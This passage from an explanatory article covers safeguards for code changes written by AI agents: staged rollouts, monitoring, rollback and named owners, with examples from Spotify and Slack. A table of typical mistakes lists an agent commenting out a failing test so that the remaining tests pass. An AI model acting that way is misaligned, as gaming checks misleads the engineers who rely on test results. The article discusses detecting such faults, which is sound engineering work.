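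The effects of a maintenance change are easier to judge than those of a new feature. A dependency upgrade should usually leave users' behavior and the error rate unchanged, so any clear difference is a reason to stop. A new feature is supposed to change what users do, so somebody has to decide whether the change is an improvement. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of the experiments it runs on its testing platform.

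A team can also migrate its repositories in stages. If an agent has made the same mistake in 200 services, merging ten first and waiting a few days limits the damage to ten. But waiting slows the migration, and speed is one of the main attractions of using agents. Spotify recently completed a Java migration across its backend services in three days. A fault that takes a week to appear, such as a slow increase in memory use, would have reached every service before the first one failed.

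### Monitoring

Monitoring has to catch whatever gets through the staged release. Spotify's *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report* describes how monitoring can fall short. On June 24, 2026, the company's systems for processing video podcasts ran out of capacity, and new episodes were delayed for hours. One cause was a bug that reduced throughput by about 10% after a move to more powerful hardware. Spotify had coped with the loss until a batch job, a spike in new episodes and a more demanding video format added to the load.

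Monitoring produced the first alerts at 13:30, but for four hours nobody recognized how serious they were. Engineers stopped the batch job at 16:35, but the formal response began only at 17:34, three minutes after the first complaint from a podcast creator.

Small regressions are even harder to notice. Singer writes that individual releases of the mobile app can look healthy while minor problems accumulate. Suppose each weekly release makes the app 0.5% slower, and an alert goes off only if a release is 2% slower than the one before. The alert would never go off, and after a year the app would be about 30% slower. Comparing each release with a fixed version from months ago would reveal the trend.

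The table gives some typical mistakes and the layer most likely to catch each one first.

| Mistake | Where it is likely to come to light | Why it gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| The code calls a function that the new version removed | Build or tests | This is the first check |
| The agent commented out a failing test | A judge, or a script that flags edited tests | The remaining tests pass |
| The agent matched the wrong data field | Manual testing by the owning team | The pipeline runs without errors |
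| The program crashes under heavy traffic | Staged release | Tests send it very little traffic |
| Memory use climbs for days | Monitoring | The staged release ends too soon |
| Files arrive in a different order | Review, if somebody has read the release notes | Nothing crashes, and the tests don't check the order |

### Rollback and a named owner

Slack, the workplace messaging company, found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025), notes on a post by the company's engineers. Customers told Slack that an interruption became more disruptive after about ten minutes and that they treated a shorter one as a "blip". Slack therefore aims to detect and fix problems caused by its changes automatically within ten minutes, which leaves little time for a person to diagnose the cause before rolling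 back to the version that worked.

Dependency upgrades are often easy to reverse, because the project's history contains the old manifest and lockfile, and the old version is usually still available to download. Reversal is harder if the new version has already changed the format of stored data, because the old version may not be able to read it. Reversing a security update also restores the vulnerability it fixed. If a migration has reached 200 services, the company needs enough build machines to restore all of them at once, which it may never have tried. Someone also has to stop the bot from merging the same upgrade again.

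A person has to be responsible for these decisions, because an agent can't be. When a person writes a change, colleagues know whom to call if it fails, but for an automated change the company has to name someone in advance. At Spotify, whoever owns a library is responsible for moving all its users to the new version, and a central catalog records which team owns each service. A migration needs both the library's owner, who can halt the change everywhere after the first few failures, and the service's team, which is more likely to notice that something is wrong and to know whether it matters. Scheduling upgrades during that team's working hours means its members are at work if something goes wrong.
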